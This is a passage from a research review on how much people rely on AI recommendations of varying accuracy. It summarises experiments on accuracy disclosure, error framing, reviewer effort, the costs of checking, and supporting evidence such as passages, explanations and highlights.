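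The stated accuracy affected how often people switched to the model's answer before that screen appeared, and had a smaller effect afterwards. So two reviewers who have watched a system get 80 percent of documents right may rely on it to different degrees if they read different accuracy figures on their first day. A bonus of ten cents for each correct answer made no significant difference.

Stated accuracy matters less when the model does badly. In a second experiment, it still had an effect after people saw the model get every prediction right, but at most a very small one after they saw it get 55 percent right. A third experiment found that observed accuracy affected people's trust regardless of the stated accuracy. People also seemed to compare the model's accuracy with their own and to trust it more if it had done better, unless it had fallen well short of its stated accuracy. In *When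 Confidence Meets Accuracy*, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) also showed people the model's confidence in each prediction. Whether people followed the model generally depended more on its stated and observed accuracy than on its confidence.

Participants in the speed-dating experiments saw an exact tally, which few document reviewers get. Even with full feedback, a short run of cases is a poor guide to a system's accuracy. Over eight documents, a system that is right 75 percent of the time has a 42 percent chance of getting at least as many right as one that is right 85 percent of the time.

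### Where an imperfect system stops helping

Wickens and Dixon (2007), in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and estimated that people do better without an automated aid when its reliability is below about 70 percent. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* puts the threshold at around 75 percent and adds that people may keep depending on an aid below that point even when they would do better to ignore it.

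An aid that is right 80 percent of the time is above both thresholds for being helpful. But neither threshold can hold for every task, because how accurate an aid must be to help depends on how accurate people are without it.

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, found a clear benefit from an AI that was right only 60 percent of the time. In their experiment, 545 people read transcripts of a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claimed to be the same person and two were lying. Participants picked the one they thought was genuine, then saw an AI's guess and chose whether to switch to it. The researchers ran the language model GPT-4 on 132 transcripts and assembled sets of five in which it was right once, twice or three times (20, 40 or 60 percent). About half the participants learned this accuracy before deciding whether to switch.

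| AI's accuracy | Switched, accuracy hidden | Switched, accuracy disclosed | Change in own accuracy, hidden | Change in own accuracy, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 22 percent | 14 percent | −5 points | +0.4 points |
| 40 percent | 24 percent | 17 percent | −2 points | +2 points |
| 60 percent | 25 percent | 23 percent | about +10 points | about +10 points |

The switching rates are shares of all transcripts. The only statistically significant changes in accuracy were the five-point loss and the two ten-point gains.

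When the accuracy was hidden, people switched their answers about equally often whichever AI they had. All three groups expected their AI to get about three transcripts in five right. Other participants, who were asked before the advice appeared and rewarded for a correct estimate, gave much the same answer. That estimate was right for the best AI but far too high for the worst. Disclosing the accuracy therefore reduced reliance on the two weaker AIs, left reliance on the best one almost unchanged, and prevented the loss that the worst one had caused.

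None of the three AIs was more accurate than people expected, so the experiment can't show whether disclosing accuracy would increase reliance on a system that is right 80 percent of the time. An increase would be the natural prediction if people expect it to be right only 60 percent of the time.

People who were told that the AI was right 60 percent of the time also switched to its answer too rarely. They were right on about 37 percent of transcripts before the advice and 46 to 48 percent after it, but would have been right on 60 percent if they had switched every time. A likely reason is that they estimated their own accuracy at about 60 percent on average, so the AI seemed no better than they were. Knowing the AI's accuracy is of limited use to people who overestimate their own, and the feedback screen that Yin and colleagues used had the advantage of showing both. People who learned that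 the AI was right 20 percent of the time, which is worse than picking a contestant at random, still switched to its answer on 14 percent of transcripts.

Comparisons between the three AIs are less reliable than comparisons between hidden and disclosed accuracy, because each AI had a different set of transcripts. The worst AI's transcripts were also harder for people, who got only 28 percent of them right without help.

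### How the figure is presented

An error rate of 20 percent and an accuracy of 80 percent are the same fact, but people might react to them differently. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested this with 175 students, who played doctors diagnosing an invented disease. They classified images of tissue by whether dark or light cells were more common, with an AI's recommendation on the screen. One group read that 20 percent of the recommendations were wrong, another read that 80 percent were correct, and a third got no figure. The AI was actually wrong on 10 of the 60 images, and all 10 had 40 percent dark cells.

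On the last five of those ten images, the "20 percent wrong" group made significantly fewer errors than the group with no figure. Vicente and Matute conclude that emphasising the risk of error works better than emphasising accuracy. But when they compared the two wordings directly, they found no sign of a difference, so the experiment better supports the weaker claim that a figure can help. They cite Kim and Song, who also found no difference between the wordings, although people accepted fewer recommendations with either figure than with none. In an older study, Lacson and colleagues did find that the wording mattered.

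The students who were given no accuracy figure made more errors on the second five of these images than on the first five, while the other groups stayed fairly steady. Yet at the end they estimated the AI's error rate at 22 percent, closer to the true 17 percent than the estimates of the "20 percent wrong" group (27 percent) and the "80 percent correct" group (35 percent). Knowing roughly how often the AI was wrong did not stop them from accepting wrong recommendations, even though they could have caught each one by comparing the amounts of two colours.

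An accuracy figure can also cover only one kind of error. In *Effect of AI Performance, Perceived Risk, and Trust on Human Dependence*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked people to tell photographs of faces from synthetic images, and analysed 390 responses. Each participant judged 32 images with each of two supposed AI systems. Participants read that one system wrongly labelled 3 percent of real photographs as synthetic, and the other 30 percent. There was no AI, and half the labels were wrong in both cases, so any difference in how people treated the two systems came from the descriptions.

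In one group, people followed 59 percent of the "synthetic" labels from the system with few false alarms and 53 percent of those from the one with more. They were right to follow the first system more often, but the difference was small compared with the difference in how accurate the labels would be. If both systems caught 80 percent of synthetic images, and half of all the images were synthetic, a "synthetic" label would be right 96 percent of the time from the first system and 73 percent of the time from the second.

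The same people followed "real" labels more often when they came from the system with more false alarms (74 percent against 67 percent). That makes sense only if they assumed that a system that flags so many images would rarely miss a synthetic one. Nobody had told them how often either system missed one. If both missed the same share of synthetic images, a "real" label from the system with more false alarms would be slightly less likely to be correct. A bank that tells its staff only how often the software flags genuine licences similarly leaves them to guess how often it misses forgeries.

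A second group had first read about the harm that synthetic images can do. They followed "synthetic" labels more often from the system with more false alarms (63 percent against 57), whereas the first group did the opposite. They treated "real" labels from the two systems about equally. They may have preferred a false alarm to a missed fake, but they reported no greater sense of risk than the first group, so the reason for the difference is unclear. Trust ratings barely changed with the stated figure, averaging 3.75 out of 7 for the system with few false alarms and 3.62 for the other.

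### How strongly people respond to errors they see

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, measured how much seeing an AI tool's errors reduces people's willingness to use it. Their 577 participants first watched the tool try to draw ten diagrams from written instructions. It failed on one, three or five of them, and a summary then showed the percentage. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward each time it produced the right one.

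For each diagram, participants named the most they would pay to use the tool, and the computer drew a price at random. If the price was no higher than the bid, the participant paid that price and used the tool. Otherwise, they kept their money and did not use it. The bid determines only whether someone buys, not how much they pay, so they gain nothing by bidding low. The best bid is what using the tool is worth to them, which is 45 cents for someone who expects it to succeed nine times in ten and doesn't mind risk.

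| Demonstrations that failed | Value of one attempt at that success rate | Mean bid |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | $0.45 | $0.27 |
| 30 percent | $0.35 | $0.24 |
| 50 percent | $0.25 | $0.21 |

The tool's success rate fell from 90 percent in the first row to 50 percent in the last. This reduced the value of an attempt by 20 cents, but bids fell by only six cents. People bid less than the benchmark in every group, and the gap was much larger when the tool was reliable.

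The benchmark is rough. Participants had to write their own instructions for the tool, and some probably disliked the effort or the risk, which would lower their bids. Ten demonstrations are also a small sample, so it was reasonable for participants to give some weight to what they already believed about AI. But their bids differed by six cents, which corresponds to a 12-point difference in expected success rate, while the success rates in the demonstrations differed by 40 points. This would happen if participants gave their earlier beliefs as much weight as about 23 demonstrations, more than twice the ten they saw.

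The study also tested whether it matters which tasks the tool fails on. AI systems sometimes fail at things people find easy while succeeding at things people find hard. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because they make a tool seem harder to predict. Mean bids were 23 cents after failures on easy diagrams and 25 cents after failures on hard ones, a difference that was not statistically significant. The estimate is precise enough to make a true gap of five cents unlikely, but not a gap of two cents.

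Other results showed some signs of an effect. Failures on easy diagrams lowered people's general expectations of AI more than failures on hard ones did, based on questionnaires given before and after. In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI bid less after seeing five failures on easy diagrams than after seeing five on hard ones. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people may not mind an unusual pattern of errors if it is easy to see, as both patterns were in this experiment. The researchers expect errors with no visible pattern to reduce reliance more.

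These bids measure how willing people are to use a tool before they see its output. A reviewer sees the recommendation and the document together on the screen, and could respond more strongly to an obvious mistake.

### Whether a more accurate system can make the team worse

If reviewers behave the same way whatever the AI's accuracy, a better AI usually helps. The reviewer described earlier, who accepts 90 percent of right recommendations and rejects half of the wrong ones, would improve from 82 to 86 percent accuracy if the AI's accuracy rose from 80 to 90 percent. But Dell'Acqua argues in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* that people put in less effort when the AI is better, so the human-AI team can end up less accurate.

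In one model, a recruiter earns one point for a correct decision about a job candidate. The recruiter can follow the AI or give up part of that point to investigate, which always reveals the right answer. Suppose investigating takes away 0.2 points, leaving 0.8. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, following it earns 0.75 on average, so the recruiter investigates every candidate and is always right. If the AI is right 85 percent of the time, following it earns 0.85 on average, so the recruiter stops investigating and team accuracy drops from 100 to 85 percent.

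In the full model, the AI's signal can be more convincing for some candidates than for others. If the cost of investigating is *C*, the recruiter investigates only when the probability that the candidate is good lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. A more precise AI leaves fewer candidates in that range. Team accuracy is therefore perfect with a useless AI, because the recruiter investigates everyone, perfect with a flawless AI, and lower in between.

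The recruiter in this model isn't making a mistake, since they earn 0.85 with the more accurate AI instead of 0.8. The loss falls on an employer who cares more about errors than the recruiter does, so Dell'Acqua suggests stronger incentives as one possible remedy.

The result also depends on the assumption that a person who investigates is right more often than the AI. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that effort doesn't guarantee a right answer, and argues that the same tension would remain if effort only improved the odds. But if a person who investigates is still right less often than the AI, the team is more accurate when that person accepts the AI's recommendation instead.

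To test the argument, he hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 job applications each and pick out candidates above a certain level of mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills, so each candidate's test result was available. Each recruiter had either no AI or one that was right 100 percent, about 85 percent or about 75 percent of the time. Those with an AI read a description of its accuracy and practised with it on eight applications, with feedback. The main results come from the final 32 applications, which had no feedback, and leave out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

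| AI | Recommendations followed | Seconds per application | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72.3 percent |
| 75 percent accurate | 53 percent | 30 | 75.4 percent |
| 85 percent accurate | 74 percent | 19 | 74.4 percent |
| Flawless | 85 percent | 19 | 84.8 percent |

Recruiters whose AI was right 75 percent of the time spent about ten seconds longer on each application than recruiters with no AI or a more accurate one. This is the strongest evidence that people make less effort when the AI is more accurate, though the number of times recruiters clicked to open parts of an application did not differ significantly between the groups. An MIT experiment on fact-checking also found reduced effort.

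The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is much weaker. The one-point gap in accuracy between recruiters using the 75 and 85 percent AIs could easily be chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the less accurate AI did about 0.2 points better on a ten-point score that also took account of their confidence in each decision, a difference on the border of statistical significance.

In *Human-AI collaboration* (December 2024), Collins described the study as an unpublished working paper and doubted that the difference in accuracy would replicate. He pointed out that the descriptions of the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the percentage. One AI was said to have performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other was said to have performed "well" and made "some". Any of these words could have affected how hard people worked.

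Collins's main objection is that Dell'Acqua's recruiters would have been right 85 percent of the time if they had followed every recommendation from the 85 percent AI. They were right 74 percent of the time because they overrode so many good recommendations, and inattention can't explain that. A reviewer who accepts everything is exactly as accurate as the AI, so replacing an 80 percent AI with a 90 percent one can reduce accuracy through inattention only if the attentive reviewer and the old AI were together right more than 90 percent of the time. The recruiters were far less accurate than that.

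The results for the 75 percent AI are also odd. If recruiters followed 53 percent of its recommendations and were right 75.4 percent of the time, they must have rejected about 95 percent of its wrong recommendations and about 31 percent of its right ones. That is a surprisingly high rate of catching errors for people who were right on 72 percent of applications without help, especially since their instructions described the AI's mistakes as close calls.

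Other evidence suggests that better advice improves results, though by less than it could. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (Solans, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) describes an online game in which people chose where on a map to drill for oil and saw the result after each attempt. They received recommendations of low, medium or high accuracy. Following the recommendations alone would have scored 33, 48 and 74 points per attempt, while people who received them scored 70, 75 and 77. Moving from medium to high accuracy therefore added 26 points to the AI's score but only two to the score of the people using it.

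People in this game drilled closer to the recommended spot when the recommendations were better, and largely ignored the worst ones. As a result, the worst ones seem to have done no harm, since people without any recommendations scored about 69 points, averaged over the three maps. In a survey afterwards, however, people's stated acceptance of the system varied little with its accuracy. They also showed no general sign of putting in less effort, as they took about 50 percent longer with recommendations than without. But they saw the result of every choice within seconds, which made it unusually easy to learn how far to rely on the system.

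The effort argument is more convincing for documents that a person can check almost perfectly given enough time. Suppose court clerks use an AI that is right on 80 percent of filings, but they also look up every cited case and are right on 98 percent. If the court then buys an AI that is right on 95 percent and the clerks stop looking cases up, accuracy falls from 98 to 95 percent.

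## How reliance changes when the reviewer can check the recommendation

A reviewer who has the source document can check a recommendation against it, or against other evidence, before accepting or rejecting the recommendation. For instance, the reviewer can magnify the print on a licence or look up a quotation that a court filing cites. Checking takes time, so the reviewer also has to decide which recommendations to check.

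### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose a reviewer who doesn't check accepts the recommendation, and so is right 80 percent of the time. Checking costs *c* and makes the reviewer right with probability *q*. If a right decision is worth *V* more than a wrong one, checking pays when

(*q* − 0.8)*V* > *c*

If checking raises the reviewer's accuracy from the recommendation's 80 percent to 95 percent, and a right decision is worth $10, a check is worth up to $1.50. That pays for three minutes of an employee's time at $30 an hour. If the recommendation is right 94 percent of the time, the same check is worth only $0.10, which pays for 12 seconds.

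The value of checking falls steeply as the AI improves because the reviewer has fewer errors to correct and more chances to overturn a right recommendation. Suppose the check gives the right answer on 95 percent of documents, whether or not the AI was right about them. With the 80 percent system, a reviewer who checks 100 documents corrects, on average, 19 of the AI's 20 mistakes and wrongly overturns 4 of its 80 right recommendations, for a net gain of 15 correct decisions. With a 94 percent system, the reviewer corrects an average of 5.7 of 6 mistakes and wrongly overturns 4.7 of 94 right recommendations, for a net gain of one.

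At 50 cents a check, then, a sensible reviewer would check the 80 percent system and accept whatever the 94 percent system recommends. But if a right decision is worth $1,000, checking the 94 percent system is worth up to $10, so the reviewer would check that system too. A bank may well lose $1,000 from a forged licence, but the employee deciding whether to check it usually doesn't bear that loss.

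The 80 percent accuracy is an average, and a reviewer who knows more about a document should use the accuracy for that kind of document. In the earlier example, the AI was right on 90 percent of sharp scans and 50 percent of blurred ones. If checking is equally accurate on both, it is worth up to $0.50 on a sharp scan and $4.50 on a blurred one. If each check costs $1, the reviewer should check only the blurred scans.

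### Whether people weigh the cost

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people roughly weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right, often without noticing, and accept the AI's answer when the effort doesn't seem worthwhile. On this view, over-reliance is a choice that depends on effort and reward, not an unavoidable bias. One of their examples is that people rarely send a suggested automatic reply to an important email from their boss.

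This account suggests why many experiments have found that explanations don't reduce over-reliance. Checking an AI's explanation of its answer to a reading-comprehension question, for example, can take about as much effort as reading the passage. If an explanation doesn't make checking easier, it gives people who weren't going to check no new reason to do so.

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested how the effort of checking an AI's answer affects over-reliance. In their five studies, 731 people looked for the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not change over-reliance in easy mazes, but they reduced it in harder ones, where checking the explanation took much less effort than solving the maze. The reduction was larger when the explanations were easier to follow. People also over-relied less when a right answer paid more. In the last study, people placed a higher monetary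 value on explanations that were easy to understand or were for hard mazes.

These results fit the formula well, but, as *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* points out, the research covered only over-reliance. A reviewer who becomes warier of all advice may accept less wrong advice but also reject more correct advice, and so be no more accurate.

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises a stronger claim by Fok and Weld about explanations, that help from an AI improves people's decisions only if it makes the AI's advice easier to check. Taken literally, this seems too strong, since an explanation can also raise accuracy just by persuading reviewers to accept more recommendations, as in the earlier example of licence-checking software. But persuasion can only bring reviewers up to the AI's own accuracy. To do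 better than the AI, they have to tell its right recommendations from its wrong ones, and most reviewers will need evidence they can check to do that.

### Checking less as the system seems more reliable

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, sets out a process model of checking for people who judge claims with an AI's help and then learn the right answer. Their estimate of the AI's accuracy starts from the figure they have read and moves towards what they see:

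estimated accuracy = (*k* × stated accuracy + right recommendations seen) ÷ (*k* + all recommendations seen)

Here *k* is the weight the reviewer gives the stated accuracy, measured in observed recommendations. A reviewer might read that a system is right 80 percent of the time and give that figure the weight of ten observations. If the first ten recommendations are all right, the reviewer's estimate rises to 90 percent (18 ÷ 20). A system with a true accuracy of 80 percent has about an 11 percent chance of getting its first ten recommendations right. In the dollar example, this run would cut the apparent value of a check from $1.50 to $0.50, although the system's accuracy has not changed.

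In the model, people are less likely to check as the AI's estimated accuracy or the effort of checking rises, and more likely to check if they trust their own ability to judge the evidence. These factors don't matter if the task can't be completed by copying the AI's verdict. For example, a bank could require staff to type in the expiry date printed on a licence, so that they have to look at the licence.

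Trattner is mainly interested in what people learn. Each check is also practice, so people who work with a very accurate AI, and so check less, may end up worse at judging claims on their own. If so, *q* in the checking formula isn't fixed, because reviewers who rarely check get worse at it, which makes checking even less worthwhile. Trattner tests the model only in simulations, so this loss of skill is a prediction. There is better evidence for the link between reliability and checking. Trattner cites work by Bahner and colleagues, in which people who had experienced an aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard about them.

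In the model, people always find out whether the AI was right. Many document reviewers don't, and a reviewer who stops checking also stops finding errors. That reviewer could easily take not finding any as a sign that the system is reliable.

### Alarms that people can and can't check

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, varied both the reliability of an alarm system and people's ability to check it. In four experiments, 256 participants ran the control room of a simulated chemical plant. The alarm went off when the system judged a container faulty, and participants decided whether to send it for reworking. They earned points for right decisions and lost points for wrong ones. They also earned points on other tasks at the same time. Depending on the group, 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the alarms were right. Participants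 in the first experiment practised on 100 containers with feedback, and then saw the true figures.

Those participants, 56 students, could not check the alarms. When 70 or 90 percent of alarms were right, 16 of 21 participants acted on nearly all of them, which is the best policy without checking. A much smaller share did so in the study by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, where most students matched their response rate to the alarms' reliability. When half the alarms or fewer were right, 16 of 35 participants ignored more than nine in ten, three acted on nearly all, and the other 16 were in between. Ignoring alarms that are mostly false can be sensible, but it leaves the true ones without a response.

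In the other three experiments, participants could check an alarm against the plant's data, though checking took time away from their other tasks. Being able to check greatly reduced the tendency to ignore alarms. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier review by Bliss that found a similar pattern. In studies where participants could check, at most 12 percent of them responded to every alarm the same way, compared with up to 52 percent where they couldn't.

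The benefit of access didn't depend on how much effort a check took. This counts against the cost-benefit account, although the extra effort may have been too small to outweigh the value of a right answer. The benefit did depend on how much else participants had to do, which fits the account well, because checking takes time away from other work. A bank that gives its reviewers a longer queue therefore makes each check less worthwhile, even if it takes as long as before.

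Manzey and colleagues expected people to check most when half the alarms were right, and least when 10 or 90 percent were. When only 10 percent are right, there is little doubt about what to do, because someone who ignores an alarm will be right 90 percent of the time. The same reasoning applies to the checking formula, where 0.8 stands for the accuracy of the best decision the reviewer could make without checking. If a recommendation is unreliable enough, that decision is to reject it.

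In the earlier pile of 1,000 documents, of which 100 were defective, only 31 percent of the AI's "defective" verdicts were right. A reviewer who overruled all of these verdicts without checking the documents would be right 69 percent of the time. A check that is 95 percent accurate is therefore worth about $2.60 per flagged document. The AI's "valid" verdicts were right 97 percent of the time, so replacing them with the result of the check would make the reviewer slightly less accurate. Checking those documents is worthwhile only if missing a forgery is much worse than wrongly refusing a customer.

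### Full article, passages or explanation

Reviewers who check a recommendation still need something to check it against. Irons and colleagues, at the Australian science agency CSIRO, compared three kinds of supporting material. Their 162 participants judged answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three news articles about conserving threatened species. Each article had five answers, such as the location of the study, the threats to the animal and the main finding. On average, 30 percent of the answers were wrong.

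One group of 54 could open and search the full article. The other two groups could not see it. One of them saw the three paragraphs that shared the most relevant words with the answer, chosen by a standard search-engine method. The remaining 54 saw an explanation written by a language model.

| | Full article | Retrieved passages | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
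| Judgements that were right | 85.7 percent | 83.1 percent | 80.8 percent |
| Answers accepted | 71.5 percent | 64.7 percent | 86.5 percent |
| Wrong answers rejected (implied) | 74 percent | 81 percent | 41 percent |
| Right answers accepted (implied) | 91 percent | 84 percent | 98 percent |

Passages and explanations both saved time, and the differences in overall accuracy were not statistically significant. But people who saw explanations caught only about half as many of the AI's errors as people who saw passages.

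The last two rows are calculated from the ones above. Accuracy counts right answers accepted and wrong answers rejected, while the acceptance rate counts all accepted answers, right or wrong. Subtracting the acceptance rate from the accuracy gives the number of wrong answers rejected minus the number of wrong answers accepted. For the full article, the difference is 14.2 per 100 answers. Assuming that exactly 30 percent of the answers in each group were wrong, people rejected 22.1 wrong answers per 100 and accepted 7.9, so they caught 74 percent of the wrong answers.

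Irons and colleagues also chart and test accuracy on the wrong answers alone. The explanation group did significantly worse than both others, by 1.18 standard deviations compared with the full-article group and 1.78 compared with the passage group. This suggests that the passage group caught the most errors, which puts the groups in the same order as the calculation.

People who saw the passages also rejected more of the right answers, about 16 percent compared with 9 percent for people who saw the full article. Much of this probably came from answers that drew on several parts of an article. Irons and colleagues found no effect of the supporting material on accuracy for short answers, such as a location. For lists and summaries, people were significantly more accurate with the full article than with the explanations, and the passage group accepted fewer answers than the full-article group.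 Three paragraphs may not contain everything needed to confirm a summary, and people seem to have treated a missing detail as a sign of error.

Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the researchers had instructed the model to justify the answer, although it sometimes produced objections to wrong answers anyway. The experiment therefore shows what can happen when people mistake a one-sided argument for an independent check. An AI that actually looked for mistakes might do better.

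People didn't rate the explanations as more trustworthy than the passages or the article. But the group that saw explanations gave the AI that produced the answers a higher trust rating (5.4 out of 7) than the passage group (4.3) or the full-article group (4.1). Irons and colleagues suggest that people who accepted more answers may have concluded from having done so that the AI was accurate.

All three groups did better than the 70 percent they would have achieved by accepting every recommendation. However, the researchers left out articles on which participants hadn't opened enough of the supporting material. The results therefore show how well people check with each kind of material, but give little evidence of how often they would open it at work.

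### Evidence without a verdict

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, tested which parts of an AI's output helped people judge whether sentences written by the company's Gemini model were factually accurate. A second AI searched the web, selected quotations as evidence, reasoned about each claim in the sentence and gave a verdict with a confidence score. Different groups saw different parts of this output, and one group saw none of it.

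The main comparison covered 280 sentences on which the AI had low confidence, because the researchers were also studying a system that sends only uncertain cases to people. The AI's verdict was right on about 60 percent of them. People who saw the search results and selected quotations, but no reasoning or verdict, were right on 73.3 percent, significantly more often than people without help.

| | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong |
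|---|---|---|
| People without help | 71.3 percent | 61.5 percent |
| People who saw search results and quotations | 79.3 percent | 64.0 percent |

Of the versions tested, only the quotations helped when the AI's hidden verdict was right without doing detectable harm when it was wrong. People who saw quotations, reasoning and verdicts together reached 84 to 86 percent when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Search results without selected quotations made no clear difference either way, and neither did a debate format, in which people saw one case that the sentence was accurate and another that it was inaccurate.

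One likely reason for the result is that an AI can find good evidence and still reach the wrong verdict. It may find the relevant sentence on a web page but misread it, and someone who sees only the quotation can still read it correctly. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that they sorted cases by whether the final verdict was right, not by whether the evidence was.

Withholding the verdict also prevents people from following it when it is right. If the AI had been right on 80 percent of these sentences and people had performed at the same rates, those who saw quotations would have been right 76 percent of the time, so they would have done better by accepting every verdict. Withholding verdicts makes the most sense where the AI is no better than its reviewers, as was the case on these low-confidence sentences.

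The benefit also disappeared with practice. In a later round, after many of the raters had done similar tasks, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 82.7 percent, up from 75.1 percent in the first round. On the low-confidence sentences, quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdict and confidence score made people less accurate than they were alone. This is a serious limitation for tools meant for experienced staff, because a clerk who has learned to find the relevant passage may gain little from an AI that finds it for them.

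### Breaking a check into steps

Another way to make checking easier is to divide it into parts. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (He, Hemmer and colleagues, 2025), 233 people judged ten factual claims using extracts from Wikipedia. Each claim combined three smaller ones. For example, one claim was that the General Agreement on Trade in Services is a treaty, that its purpose was to extend the trading system to services, and that all members of the World Trade Organization are parties to it. People gave an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. The AI was right on seven of the ten claims.

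People who judged each claim as a whole were right 71 percent of the time. Those who had to work through the three parts first were right 66 percent of the time. Another group also had to rate how useful each extract was, a step meant to make them read more carefully. They reported a higher mental load and were right 62 percent of the time.

In He and colleagues' results for individual claims, working in steps led people to reject more good advice without helping them to catch more bad advice. On the seven claims where the AI was right, accuracy averaged about 80 percent for people who worked in steps and 86 percent for people who judged each claim whole. On the three claims where the AI was wrong, both groups averaged 34 percent. People who worked in steps did better on one of the three (26 percent against 9) and worse on another (15 percent against 33). These results give little support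 to the paper's suggestion that working in steps can still help when the AI's advice is misleading.

Accuracy fell most, from 80 to 50 percent, on a true claim about a Native American chief's naval service. The extracts didn't contain enough information to settle one of the claim's three parts. A reviewer might overlook that gap when judging the claim as a whole, but not when giving a separate answer on each part.

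In Zhang, Foster and Sedoc's theoretical model of a person questioning an AI about its answer, each extra check makes the person less likely to accept a false claim but more likely to reject a true one. Suppose a reviewer judges each part of a claim correctly 90 percent of the time, with independent mistakes, and accepts the claim only if all three parts pass. The reviewer will then accept a true claim only 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Splitting a check into parts helps only if the parts are enough easier to judge than the whole to make up for this.

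Their model also shows that a partial check is likely to miss a single error. If a conference schedule breaks one of its 50 requirements, an organiser who checks one requirement at random has a 2 percent chance of finding the problem. If one of the 20 citations in a filing is invented, a clerk who looks up five at random has a 25 percent chance of finding it.

The fact-checking experiment had one encouraging result. Among people who worked in steps, the half who judged the parts more accurately were right on 70 percent of the full claims, compared with 58 percent for the other half. He and colleagues take this as a sign that the method works for people who consider the steps properly. But people who are good at judging the parts are probably good at judging full claims too, so the steps may not have helped.

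### Pointing to the evidence on the page

Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *PAGEGUIDE*, tested a simpler kind of help, a browser extension that answers questions about web pages and highlights the text, or marks the part of an image, that supports each answer. 92 students each judged the results of eight tasks, with the highlights on for half of them. Some tasks involved finding a fact on a long page such as a timetable. Others involved several steps across websites, such as looking up what a film character wears and adding the clothes to a shopping basket.

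People were right 77 percent of the time with highlights and 65 percent without. Accuracy rose from 71 to 86 percent when the AI's answer was right and from 60 to 70 percent when it was wrong, so people got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the CSIRO study, by contrast, people accepted both right and wrong answers more often when they were given explanations.

People also did less searching of their own. In fact-finding tasks, they selected text on the page 1.2 times on average with highlights and 4.2 times without. The effect on time is less clear. Nguyen and colleagues report a fall from 73 to 67 seconds overall, but both figures are lower than the averages they give for either type of task, so at least some of the numbers can't be simple averages of the same trials. When the AI's answer was wrong, the highlights saved no time. This makes sense because highlights can save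 time by taking people straight to the evidence, and a wrong answer may have no good evidence to highlight.

These studies used AIs of different accuracy, so their overall results aren't directly comparable. The table shows how accurate people would be with an AI that is right 80 percent of the time, if they accepted right answers and rejected wrong ones at the same rates as in each study.

| Study and support | Projected accuracy | AI errors left uncorrected, per 100 documents |
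|---|---|---|
| Irons and colleagues: full article | 87 percent | 5 |
| Irons and colleagues: retrieved passages | 83 percent | 4 |
| Irons and colleagues: AI explanation | 87 percent | 12 |
| He and colleagues: whole claims | 76 percent | 13 |
| He and colleagues: claims in steps | 71 percent | 13 |
| Nguyen and colleagues: no highlights | 69 percent | 8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues: highlights | 83 percent | 6 |

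Being able to check recommendations doesn't guarantee a better result than accepting them all. People in He and colleagues' study had the relevant extracts, and those without highlights in the PageGuide study could look through the web pages, yet both groups would fall short of 80 percent. The tasks differ too much for the table to show which kind of support is best.

The CSIRO rows show that a weak check can be harder to notice when the AI is more accurate. When the AI was right on 70 percent of answers, people with explanations were about five points less accurate than people with the full article. At 80 percent the two groups would be nearly level, because people who accept the AI's answers more readily let more errors through but also keep more of the right answers, which are now a larger share. An organisation that tracked only overall accuracy would see no reason to prefer the full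 article, even though people with explanations would let through more than twice as many errors.

The projections are probably optimistic, since they assume that people would check just as carefully with a more reliable system.

### Decisions that checking can't settle

In the maze studies, explanations helped more as the task got harder. *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer* (Zhang, Buchner and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite. The 200 participants read short biographies and chose each person's profession from a list of five, such as surgeon, physician or professor. An AI suggested an answer, and for about half the participants it also highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer. The AI was right on 14 of the 19 biographies each participant judged with its help.

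The researchers measured difficulty by how much people disagreed when working without the AI. A biography scored 0 if everyone gave the same answer and 1 if the five answers were equally common. For example, the score was 0.2 if 84 percent of people chose the same profession and 0.6 if 52 percent did.

On easy biographies, people who saw highlighted words accepted wrong advice less often than people who saw only the AI's answer. This advantage shrank as the biographies became harder, and on the hardest ones people with highlights accepted wrong advice slightly more often. The change with difficulty was statistically significant for agreement with wrong advice (p = 0.039), but not for accuracy on the same biographies (p = 0.118). Even on easy biographies, people with highlights chose the AI's wrong answer more often than people who saw no advice.

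The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because "hard" means different things in them. Anyone who keeps going will find the way out of a hard maze, but it takes more effort. In the checking formula, this extra effort makes an explanation that provides a shortcut more valuable. A hard biography fits two professions about equally well, and rereading it may not help. This lowers *q*, the accuracy a person can reach by checking. If *q* falls to 0.8 or below, checking a system that is right 80 percent of the time has no benefit, even if an explanation makes checking easy.

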